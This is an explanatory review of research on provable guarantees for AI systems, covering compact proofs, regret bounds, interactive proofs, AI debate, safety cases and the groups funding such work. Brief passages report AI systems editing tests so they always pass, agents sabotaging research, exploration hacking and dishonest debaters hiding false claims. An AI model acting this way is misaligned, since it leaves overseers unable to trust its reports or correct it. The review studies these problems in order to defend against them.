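*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out which calculations a trained network performs. Researchers usually judge an explanation by whether it fits a set of experiments. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) applied a stricter test by asking whether the explanation helps to prove that the network works. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers and tried 102 proof strategies.

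Suppose a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ lists, and running the network on all of them would be impossible.

A shorter proof uses the network's structure. These transformers have one layer, which gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. For each possible largest number, a program can calculate how much attention the smaller numbers could receive and how far they could distort the answer. If the right answer's lead is always greater than the worst distortion, the network is correct on every list with that largest number. The program may then need to consider only three numbers at a time, which gives 64³, or about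 260,000, combinations.

A short proof has to assume the worst about any detail it skips, so it may certify a much lower accuracy than the network really has. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, and that understanding the network also makes shorter proofs possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for measuring how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

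The main difficulty is noise in the weights. A trained weight matrix contains the pattern that produces the network's answers, plus many small terms with no discernible pattern. Suppose 10,000 of these terms each shift the output by 0.001, up or down. If the directions are random, the shifts nearly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1. A proof that doesn't include a separate check of each term has to allow for the worst case, in which all the shifts are in the same direction and total 10. If the correct answer scores 1 higher than the next-best answer, the noise is harmless in practice, but the proof fails.

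Such errors compound when one part of a network feeds into another. Gross and colleagues call this a key obstacle, and they also could not much shorten the part of the proof about copying. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, as ARC's heuristic explanations do. That would make the numbers realistic again, but the result would no longer be a proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* cites two follow-ups, from 2024 and 2025. In the first, Wilson Wu, who later joined ARC, worked with Gross and others on networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking all 14,400 inputs. Earlier explanations had given no useful bound for this task, but a threefold speedup on so few inputs is modest.

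### Guarantees for the learning algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has led research at the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, approaches the same difficulty differently. Her *learning-theoretic agenda* seeks guarantees for the learning algorithm itself. If a theorem establishes how well the algorithm will perform, nobody has to interpret what it has learned.

The usual measure is *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it had to learn. If the best policy guarantees an average reward of V per round, then:

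regret after T rounds = T × V − the agent's total reward

A bound such as 10√T allows a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.1 per round. After a million rounds, it allows an average of 0.01.

Most proofs of such bounds assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. A real environment is too complicated for any of them to do so, partly because it contains people who respond to the agent. Bengio and colleagues' cautious guardrail has the same weakness, since it can't learn a theory that starts with zero probability.

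Kosoy's answer, *infra-Bayesianism*, lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. Suppose a shop chooses a courier each day. Under an ordinary hypothesis, courier A might lose 3 per cent of parcels at random. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify only that A loses between 1 and 5 per cent and B between 2 and 3 per cent, in any pattern, even one that depends on the shop's earlier choices. The agent assumes the worst within these limits and picks B, which guarantees that at least 97 per cent of parcels arrive. Its regret is how far it falls short of that 97 per cent. The hypothesis can be true even if nobody could predict the daily losses.

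*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel, proves upper and lower bounds on regret for a broad class of such problems. The learning method works like a betting market in which a hypothesis gains weight when the actual outcome was more likely under that hypothesis than under the current forecast. The bounds apply, for example, to an agent that moves through a finite table of states. But the paper doesn't address how much computation the agent would need.

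Experiments are at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent on slot machines with two levers. Given the same fully specified hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent, it behaved identically on all four machines, which confirmed that the program worked as intended. A further experiment showed that the agent could also learn when its hypotheses left some probabilities open.

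A language model is very far from such an agent. It doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that companies' training methods satisfy such a regret bound. A regret bound also permits mistakes while the agent learns, which is acceptable for lost parcels but not for an error that ends the business. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with irreversible errors by letting the agent pass some decisions to an adviser, and proves a bound for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

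### Does the understanding grow faster than the network?

All three programmes have worked only on small or idealised systems, and a frontier model may have more than a trillion parameters. If the effort needed to explain a network grows much faster than the network's size, none of these methods will work on a model that large.

For random networks, size is not the main problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. The ratio L/n was 1/64 in the four-layer networks and 1/8 in the contest. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its ratio was 1/128. GPT-3 is a trained transformer, so the formula doesn't apply to it, but the formula does suggest that a network can grow without becoming harder to analyse, provided it grows wider as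 well as deeper.

The uncertain part is explaining what training adds to a network. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than its list of parameters. People might find the explanation as incomprehensible as the network itself, but only an algorithm has to use it. ARC also conjectures that software could find the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double what a company pays to train a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

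In *Returning to ARC*, the post announcing his return as executive director in 2026, Christiano says it is very likely that good explanations exist, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising regularities. He puts the odds that finding them is practical at "less than 50-50". The history of mathematics supports the first claim better than the second, since some patterns in the prime numbers have gone without a proof for well over a century.

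*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes an argument for optimism about finding explanations of networks. Training leads networks to learn a general rule about falling instead of just memorising that apples fall and pears fall, even though someone could have objected beforehand that this would never happen. A similar search might therefore find explanations. However, developers can measure how well a network predicts text, while nobody yet has an equally good score for how completely an explanation accounts for a trained network.

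For strict proofs, however, Gross and colleagues' results suggest that bounds are harder to obtain for deeper networks. Unexplained noise can compound with each additional layer, so either the proof has to cover more of the weights or the bound gets weaker. ARC avoids this problem by giving up certainty, and Kosoy by analysing algorithms that nobody uses to train large models.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. The first thing to look for is a method that beats sampling on a fully trained network, even one with only a few layers.

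## What do cryptography and interactive proofs promise, and what do they rule out?

ARC hopes to understand a network well enough to estimate how often it will fail. Cryptographers can sometimes do without that understanding by treating the network as untrusted and accepting only the answers it can prove. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have a great deal, and the prover can almost never convince the verifier of a false claim.

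### How a weak verifier can catch a powerful liar

Suppose a dealer claims that two vases, A and B, are different, but a shop's clerk can't see any difference. The clerk can test the claim without learning anything about vases:

1. The dealer examines both vases and is free to take notes.
2. The clerk takes them out of sight and tosses a coin to choose one.
3. The clerk shows the dealer the chosen vase and asks whether it is A or B.

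If the vases differ, an honest dealer always answers correctly. If they are identical, the dealer can only guess, with a one-half chance of being right. The chance of guessing right in all of 20 independent rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover makes the verifier accept with probability 1.

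Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than s.

The number s is the *soundness error*, and k independent rounds reduce it to sᵏ. The clerk assumes only that the coin is fair and the dealer can't see it, and nothing about the dealer's honesty or skill. An ordinary test of an AI model relies on the sample resembling future use, whereas here the verifier produces all the randomness.

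Adi Shamir showed around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. In principle, a buyer could therefore be convinced that a neural network has no counterexample without reading a proof with millions of branches. But the prover might still need exponential time to find the answers.

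### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small transformers to prove what they claim. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that:

3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

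Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6. This means no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that answers 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30. A model that answers 3 fails because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6. The proof has zero soundness error and needs only a single message.

Each model had 6.3 million settings. The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers that it had not seen in training.

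| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A user of the first model knows that about two of every 1,000 answers are wrong but can't tell which ones. With the last model, the verifier rejects about 40 of every 1,000 answers, and the remaining 960 or so are certainly right.

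The 96 per cent is an average over pairs like those in the test, and it could fall on other kinds of pairs. Soundness is a property of the verifier and holds for every pair of numbers and every model, including one trained to deceive. Distribution shift can therefore make the system less useful, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong answer.

The experiment is a proof of principle, since an ordinary program finds greatest common divisors instantly. For each task, a person has to write a sound verifier, and the training methods require a separate model. Amit and colleagues proved that the imitation method works given enough examples, but only under a convexity assumption that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

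Their other method, rewarding a model when a verifier accepts its output, resembles what developers of large language models now do with mathematics and code. The guarantee carries over only if the verifier is sound and also checks the answers the model gives in use. Software tests often aren't sound. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

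### Proofs that depend on human judgement

No formula can determine whether every passage of a long legal contract is acceptable. Theorists represent human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's result doesn't extend to computations that consult an oracle. It cites a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient interactive proof can cover all such computations. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 judgements all being right, the verifier may have to check every one.

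Chen and colleagues found protocols for conclusions that are *robust*, meaning that they stay the same if a small share ε of the judgements change. If ε is 1 per cent, the AI can support a false conclusion only by misreporting more than 100 of the 10,000 judgements. By the 3/n rule, a random check of 300 judgements would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misreport. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the contract. The full protocols need further steps because the AI could also misreport which questions came up.

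Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement should be robust because people make mistakes, and they suggest asking several people each question. This helps when readers are careless, but a conclusion can still depend on a single detail. For example, if one clause in a contract gives away ownership of the company, whether the contract is acceptable depends on that clause alone, however many people read it.

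They also give a protocol for oracles with a strong algebraic structure, in which the verifier needs to query the oracle only once. A database can be converted into such an oracle, but nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

### Debate and arguments that nobody can refute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to judge answers that people can't check alone. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one won. For example, one AI might submit a large change to a program, and the other might claim that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that depends on a software library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

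Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle the same large class of problems as Shamir's proofs, even when the computation consults human judgement. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also question whether the two AIs will be equally capable and whether one will have a reason to be truthful.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a more specific difficulty, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that one of these claims must be false. But neither can find out which, because that would require factoring the number, so the honest debater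 can't point to the error and loses.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
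4. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining sub-claim directly.

Alice earns more when Bob's error is larger, but only if she gets its direction right. Suppose she makes ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about one point, so the trick earns her very little.

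The protocol can also reject a true claim if the argument for it is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. If each sub-claim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most ε, then:

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 support it, 17 of those would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, and ρ is about 4. If only 50 support it, one error would reverse it, and ρ is 50.

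The main theorem guarantees that an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least a fixed average reward, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that, against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may therefore fail to produce a correct answer, but on average it still doesn't reward false ones.

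It follows that if Alice learns the best strategy against a Bob who responds well, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that her arguments are stable and she knows the answer to every sub-claim. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, guaranteeing 95 per cent correct answers means that each condition can fail on only about one question in 400,000. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion.

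An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the paper's definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. Theorems of this kind need the same independent checking as software, especially if a safety argument will depend on them.

### What researchers added in 2026

Li and colleagues, including those three, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now also states which sub-claims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a sub-claim to examine.

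If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, but fewer than half do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the argument has five levels like this, Bob catches the lie in about one debate in 1,000, so he needs about 3,000 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Examining every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

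This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The guarantee still requires stable arguments and a judge who decides the final sub-claims correctly.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Finding the flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries, or about 300 million for a five-level argument in which every level is as close as 50 studies out of 99. To handle such arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people make judgements.

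*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate transcript the judge has to inspect and finds that very little can be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still disclose information they shouldn't. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate theory should focus on what an AI can learn, because earlier work assumed that the AI could already solve the hard problem. This gap is serious because every protocol here needs at least one AI that has learned to play well.

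### From a theorem to a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to show. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagine an AI company that uses an agent for its own AI research and wants to be sure that the agent isn't sabotaging the work. The agent runs in a sealed data centre, and the developer would have to establish four claims:

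1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A debate theorem supports only the second claim, and only in part. The human judges must also be free of systematic errors, because a bias they all share doesn't cancel out over many debates the way random slips do. Alice might also use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim wouldn't notice.

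Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The guarantee therefore depends on the agent reaching that performance, but the theorem assumes almost perfect play and gives no amount of training after which a real agent will achieve it. An agent could also deliberately avoid trying good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out.

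Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average reward to tell whether training had worked. But a high reward is informative only if Bob is also playing well, because a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward against a weak Bob.

Experimental support for debate is mixed. Buhl and colleagues report that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but by 2025 it had not done so in tests where that gap was small or absent. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate. Even a complete argument would cover only settings where a few mistakes do little damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that none of the work it cites on alignment safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues' sketch, had been formally peer reviewed.

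### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out guarantees

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that nobody can prove an AI safe, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

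No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever pays a wrong refund. If one could, then for any program Q that makes no payments, we could write a new program that runs Q and then pays a wrong refund. The new program would pay the refund exactly when Q finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

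The theorem applies only to a checker that must give a definite answer about every program. The online shop can use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and install only the programs that the checker confirms are safe. The shop will then reject some safe programs, but the payment software with a ceiling on refunds passes easily because its programmer wrote it to be checked.

Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about a single run of a neural network, which takes a fixed number of steps on a finite set of possible inputs. The obstacle to those proofs is the amount of computation they require. The theorem does apply to an agent that can run indefinitely with unlimited memory, but an operator can limit the agent's running time or have a gatekeeper check its actions before it takes them.

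Cryptographic results show that someone can plant flaws in a model that no efficient test can find. A buyer who doesn't trust the developer therefore has good reason to demand a proof with each answer, because soundness holds even against a malicious prover.

### RESI's research plan

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to invent interactive proofs and worked on the self-proving models, founded RESI with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. (The Kalai who co-wrote *How to Avoid Debate* is Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT.) They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for encryption, and they plan four kinds of theoretical work:

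- **Definitions** would state exactly what a safe system must do.
- **Mechanisms** would be designs or protocols that provably meet a definition under stated assumptions.
- **Composition** results would show when guarantees survive as people combine systems. For example, one agent may never refund more than the price and another may never issue a voucher for more than the price, yet a customer who deals with both could receive twice the price.
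- **Impossibility results** would identify goals that no design can reach under given assumptions.

RESI also promises working demonstrations in real systems, but these are still at the planning stage, and its website lists no research results. The institute has not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups, but it lists verification, modular designs, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and law as possible directions. The 2024 experiments on greatest common divisors did not come from the institute.

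RESI expects impossibility results to help researchers reformulate problems, and recent work on interactive proofs supports this. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's proof showed that fragile computations were the obstacle, and Chen and colleagues then found protocols for robust computations. An equally precise account of which human judgements are robust would help determine how widely these protocols can be used beyond mathematics.

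## Who does this work, and how well is it coordinated?

RESI is one of about a dozen groups outside the frontier companies that work towards guarantees for AI systems. Most are small, several are less than two years old, and funding for a few grew sharply in 2026.

LawZero, which launched in June 2025, secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit. It plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

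Another nonprofit, Resolution, started in June 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented the debate training method, founded it with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Resolution wants "a priori confidence" that a superintelligent AI will behave well, meaning confidence before anyone trains it. Part of its plan is to prove asymptotic guarantees for training methods such as debate. It would prove them under assumptions about training, because it doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks, and then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Even if this worked, it would not give a failure rate for a particular product.

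Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is Resolution's only backer so far.

Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, has co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in the San Francisco Bay Area.

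The table lists the main actors. A dash means that no reliable figure turned up.

| Body | Type | Route to a guarantee | Money and staff | Main public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | British public programme | World models and proofs, now mainly for software | £59m, 2024–2027 | Theory papers and certificates for hardware designs |
| LawZero | Nonprofit, Montreal | A predictor with no reason to deceive | C$300m (September 2026) | The safety argument for Scientist AI |
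| Resolution | Nonprofit, Berkeley | Debate, learning theory and other bets | $108m, plus $52m on conditions (2026); aims for 40–80 staff by mid-2028 | Its founders' earlier work on debate and learning theory |
| ARC | Nonprofit, US | Estimates of rare failures from a network's internals | – | Methods that beat sampling on some random networks |
| RESI | Nonprofit, Cambridge, Massachusetts | Definitions and protocols modelled on cryptography | – | A research plan |
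| MAISI | Independent institute, San Francisco Bay Area | Mathematics of what networks learn | – | None yet; first full research semester in January 2027 |
| ALTER | Nonprofit, Israel | Regret bounds for learning algorithms | – | Infra-Bayesian theory |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Nonprofit, US | Software that comes with a proof | – | The vericoding benchmark and a proof of curve25519-dalek |
| Topos | Nonprofit institutes, US and UK | Mathematics for combining models and proofs | ARIA grants | Theory of how systems compose |
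| University verification groups | Universities in several countries | Proofs about trained networks | Research grants | Alpha-beta-CROWN and other verifiers |
| Alignment Project | Grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute | Several, including debate | £30m (as of June 2026) | Grants to outside researchers |
| AI Quantified | DARPA programme, announced in 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI can do | – | Research contracts |
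| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant programme | Safety methods for systems that learn | $20m (announced in 2023) | University projects and a workshop |

The public programmes are harder to track than the nonprofits. NSF's last call for proposals under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems appears to have closed in January 2024, though grants of this kind run for several years. Researchers from the team that ran the Alignment Project have left for Resolution. It is unclear whether DARPA is still starting new work under AI Quantified.

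Even the largest of these budgets are small by the standards of the AI industry. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 AI research companies founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. LawZero's new money and Resolution's full grant would together come to only 2 per cent of that sum, even with Canadian dollars counted as US dollars.

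### How to tell whether groups are coordinated

Groups can be friendly and attend the same conferences without their work fitting together. Coordination is easier to examine as five separate habits:

- using the same definitions;
- trying their methods on the same test problems;
- planning their funding together;
- having people in common;
- building on one another's results.

Nobody appears to have measured these habits across the groups in the table, so the evidence comes from individual projects, contributor lists and a few official reports. It is thin, and stronger for some of the five habits than for others.

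### Definitions

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result and warns that researchers use "non-equivalent definitions" of the main terms. Its glossary explains only how the paper uses each term and is not meant as a standard for others.

The differences affect what a guarantee means. In that glossary, verification can consist of a qualitative justification, so a well-argued report on red-teaming might count. In VNN-COMP, a verified property has to hold for every input in a region. Two suppliers who tell a buyer that their systems are "verified" may therefore have very different kinds of evidence.

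LawZero and RESI both promise AI that is "safe by design". RESI uses the phrase to mean that designers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them through mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. LawZero's published argument for Scientist AI gives a formula for the chance of a dangerous predictor, but nobody can yet calculate the quantities in it. By RESI's definition, Scientist AI has an argument that people can analyse but no usable guarantee so far.

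The best attempt at a common language is the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI, which defines three components and a set of levels for each. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple wrote it with others from several institutions. But the groups they lead or advise still use their own terms, and a method such as ARC's, which gives an estimate with no sound upper bound, doesn't fit easily into the levels.

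### Machine learning and safety engineering

An older division separates the people who train networks from those who certify aircraft, cars and medical devices. The US National Academies, with funding from Open Philanthropy, asked a committee to identify the gaps between the two groups, including in "culture and practices". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that using learned components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

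Machine-learning researchers usually start with an existing dataset, whereas safety engineers first specify which conditions the data must cover. Machine-learning researchers also mostly test a model's accuracy on its task, but an engineer has to know how the whole machine behaves with the model in it. The committee found little published guidance on how to evaluate that.

The committee also found that few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses of machine learning. It proposed benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and specify how much harm could occur in each. A system would pass if its risk, the harm multiplied by its probability, stayed below a limit for every mix of scenarios in a given range.

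Suppose a driverless car fails to notice a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters in clear weather and once in 100 in fog. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

In a foggier region, where the share is 20 per cent, the rate rises to about 21 in 10,000:

0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021

An ordinary benchmark with 1 per cent fog would give only the lower figure. If the car is permitted to drive in regions with 20 per cent fog, the proposed benchmark would use the higher one. This is close to ARIA's demand that a limit hold for every plausible starting condition.

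These findings are the considered opinion of a committee that consulted experts in both fields, rather than a measurement of how researchers work. The committee considered only physical systems and left out security. Its findings are therefore good evidence of a split over cars and robots, but only indirect evidence about language models and office agents.

The same chapter suggests that funding joint work can narrow the split. The National Academies credit an earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, with a "pivotal role" in verifying systems that contain learned components.

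### Test problems

VNN-COMP is the clearest success, because rival teams have tried their verifiers on the same problems every year since 2020.

However, the contest covers only one route. The vericoding benchmark and ARC's contest on random networks each cover another. LawZero hasn't reported results from the tests it proposed for its predictor.

Researchers could already test some of these methods on the same problem, though no such comparison appears to exist. Verifiers can fully analyze some small collision-avoidance networks, and researchers could ask how often one of these networks gives dangerous advice for a stated distribution of aircraft positions. A verifier could establish whether dangerous advice is possible, random sampling would give a statistical bound on the rate, and ARC's method would estimate the rate from the network's parameters. Because the network has only five inputs,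 researchers could also measure the true rate closely and see which method came nearest to it for a given amount of computation.

### Money and people

Several funders have pooled money. NSF and Open Philanthropy jointly funded Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, two governments back LawZero, and the Alignment Project began in July 2025 with partners that included ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. This shows that funders talk to one another, but not that they have agreed which routes need money most, and no published plan divides the work among them.

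ARIA's network comes closest to having such a plan. Its theory projects are supposed to contribute to one shared set of mathematical languages, so each team has a reason to make its work fit the others'. But a central plan depends heavily on its funder. When ARIA cancelled its planned nonprofit and turned to cybersecurity, teams that had prepared for the old plan lost their opportunity.

Coefficient Giving has become an important funder for several groups. Under its earlier name it funded the National Academies study and shared the cost of the NSF programme, and it now pays for all of Resolution's work. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for research by others and for shared community infrastructure. A funder that can act this quickly could help groups work together, but a change in its priorities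 could affect many of them at once.

A few people link most of the larger efforts. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark worked on the 2024 framework and helped to steer the first Singapore meeting and a second one in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report the second meeting's conclusions. Đorđe Žikelić, who works on certificates for systems that involve chance, contributed to the reports from both meetings. Adam Kalai took part in 2025 as an OpenAI employee, before he co-founded RESI. Kathleen Fisher worked on DARPA's programme on verified software and later became head of ARIA.

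Dalrymple represented ARIA in 2025, but the 2026 contributor list includes nobody from the agency. Neither year's list includes anyone from ARC, ALTER or Topos. These groups do some of the most mathematical work on guarantees, so the meetings brought together only part of the field.

Alignment theorists and verification engineers may be slow to learn what the others are doing, even when they know each other. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Resolution first launched under the name Sequent. Its founders learned only afterwards that a formal-verification company started by a friend and former colleague had taken the same name about a month earlier. This is weak evidence, because new organisations often keep their names private until launch.

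### Whose results other groups use

The work on Signal is the best example of one group building on another's results. Sun and colleagues tested their AI agent on a library that the Beneficial AI Foundation had already verified. Google DeepMind reportedly benefited from earlier proofs, and the foundation's Signal project can now use DeepMind's proofs. A nonprofit, a research team and a frontier company could use each other's work because they were all working on the same program and a checker can accept a proof from anyone.

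Reuse across different routes is harder to find. One rough check is to compare the citations in different accounts of the same subject. The National Academies' research agenda chapter and the subsection on quantitative verification in the second Singapore report have no references in common. The chapter's 20 footnotes include Katz's work on collision avoidance and a paper from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, but none refers to the guaranteed safe AI framework or to a publication by any of the nonprofits in the table. The subsection cites two papers, one of which presents that framework, and none of the work on verifying neural networks.

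Timing explains part of this, since the newest sources in the National Academies' chapter date from 2023 and the framework came out in 2024. The Singapore subsection is also only a few sentences long. Two texts are far too few to support a conclusion about a whole field. A proper study would trace citations among several hundred papers from each community, and I found no such study for these groups.

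The evidence about the frontier companies is slightly better. In a survey cited by Song and colleagues, Oscar Delaney and colleagues sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on safety by design and did not expect commercial incentives to change this much. The survey covers only published papers, so it could have missed internal work. It also predates DeepMind's proof of Signal's core code, which shows that at least one company now invests heavily in verified software.

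### What the two Singapore reports say about guarantees

In 2025, Song and colleagues devoted a subsection to "guaranteed safety by design" and listed three approaches: turning what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified parts. In another subsection, on verification, they called quantitative methods a "strong potential foundation" for safe systems and noted that formal verification gives a 100 per cent guarantee if its assumptions hold.

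A year later, Bengio and colleagues removed the subsection on guaranteed safety and covered its three approaches in a single sentence under verification. They say the methods aim to make systems safe by design "in some ways", but are neither common nor practical for frontier AI. They also dropped the remark about a 100 per cent guarantee.

The later report keeps the earlier one's main judgement that today's techniques can't yet provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Both give the same examples of what formal verification might cover: code that AI writes, the software around a model, and measures to contain it. All three concern ordinary software, which fits the results so far.

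The treatment may be shorter because expectations are lower, or only because the report had to make room for new subjects. The 2026 edition adds a fourth main area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, and the three research priorities it calls critical are misuse, openly released models, and AI that undermines oversight. Ammann's thesis for ARIA had also shifted towards resilience in May. Both were responding to the same rise in attacks, so the similarity is weak evidence of joint planning.

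The later report gives a more hopeful assessment of non-agentic guardrails such as LawZero's Scientist AI. It suggests that some approaches could guarantee that a guardrail will identify unsafe actions, with limits on the error. LawZero's theorems do contain such limits, but only under conditions that nobody has confirmed for a real predictor. Bengio founded LawZero and helped steer the report, so this claim is worth checking against the theorems.

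The Singapore process has produced a common list of problems with support from companies, governments and academics in many countries. It doesn't assign those problems to anyone, set common tests or control any research money.

### The case for working more closely together

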